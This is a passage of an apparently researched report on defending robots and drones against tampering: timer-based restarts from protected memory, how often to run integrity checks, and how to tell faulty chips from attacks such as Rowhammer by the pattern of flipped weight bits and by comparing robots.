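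Landing also requires a safe destination. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) notes that earlier recovery methods need planners to choose safe destinations before the mission, which makes those methods hard to adapt when conditions change.

### Restarting from a clean copy

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested a recovery system that regularly restarts the controller, without waiting for an alarm, and reloads its software from memory that an attacker cannot change. Restarting and reloading took 390 milliseconds on the computer controlling a small laboratory helicopter.

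After each restart, the computer keeps its network connections closed while a simple controller steadies the helicopter. The computer then calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to crash the helicopter, and sets a separate hardware timer to restart the computer before then. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder cannot postpone the next restart. Finally, the computer opens its connections and starts the main controller.

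The safe time before the next restart was at most 1.23 seconds for the helicopter. For a simulated warehouse heating and cooling system, it was up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, because a room changes temperature slowly. The main controller was available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% of the time in the warehouse.

The team then attacked the helicopter by shutting down its controller, falsifying its sensor readings and switching off its fans. The helicopter never hit the surface below. In the worst case, where the attack began as soon as the connections opened, it made no progress on its task because it spent most of its time restarting and recovering.

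*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) compares restarting a system on a timer with restarting it after a crash. A timer limits an intruder's control to the time before the next restart. If only a crash triggers a restart, the system stays corrupted until it crashes, and a careful intruder could avoid crashing it.

A robot with a large neural network would restart more slowly. Loading seven gigabytes of weights at two gigabytes a second takes 3.5 seconds, so a simple controller would have to hold or stop the robot while they load.

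The helicopter experiment also suggests that, for any machine, checks should run often enough that the longest detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time an attacker needs to cause serious harm. A 4.2-second pass would be far too slow for the helicopter, while a check every half hour could be enough for the heating system on a mild day.

### Telling corruption from an attack

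Someone eventually has to find out what caused a confirmed change. Repeated faults in one physical location usually mean a hardware problem. If the same memory cell gives a wrong value after each reload, even when the operator stores different data in it, the cell is probably defective. But Rowhammer attacks also work best on weak cells, and can flip the same ones repeatedly. The operator should therefore check which programs were running at the time, and whether the fault returns when only trusted software is running.

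Changes that serve a purpose suggest an attack. A random fault is unlikely to replace a supplier's account number with another valid one, or to turn one working program into another. The positions of flipped bits can also suggest an attack. A random flip in an eight-bit weight has a one in eight chance of hitting the top bit, so the chance that ten independent flips all hit top bits is about one in a billion. A faulty connection that carries only top bits could produce the same pattern by accident, but it would probably affect important and unimportant weights alike.

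Comparing robots also helps identify the cause. Each robot has 56 billion bits of weights, so two random flips on different robots are very unlikely to hit the same bit. If 50 robots show exactly the same change, the likely causes are an attack, a bad update or an incorrect reference.

The warehouse robot should stop before anyone investigates the cause, because altered weights can make it hit someone whether the cause is a worn chip or an intruder. LM-Fix is designed to detect and repair faults the same way in both cases. If it is safe to wait, the monitor should then copy the altered memory to a protected place before reloading, since a restart can erase the only evidence, as with Copy Fail.

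The response to an alarm depends on its cause. A defective chip needs replacing. After an attack, the company has to fix the vulnerability the attacker used and replace any stolen keys before reconnecting the robot. Until someone knows the cause, the robot should stay out of service and off the network.
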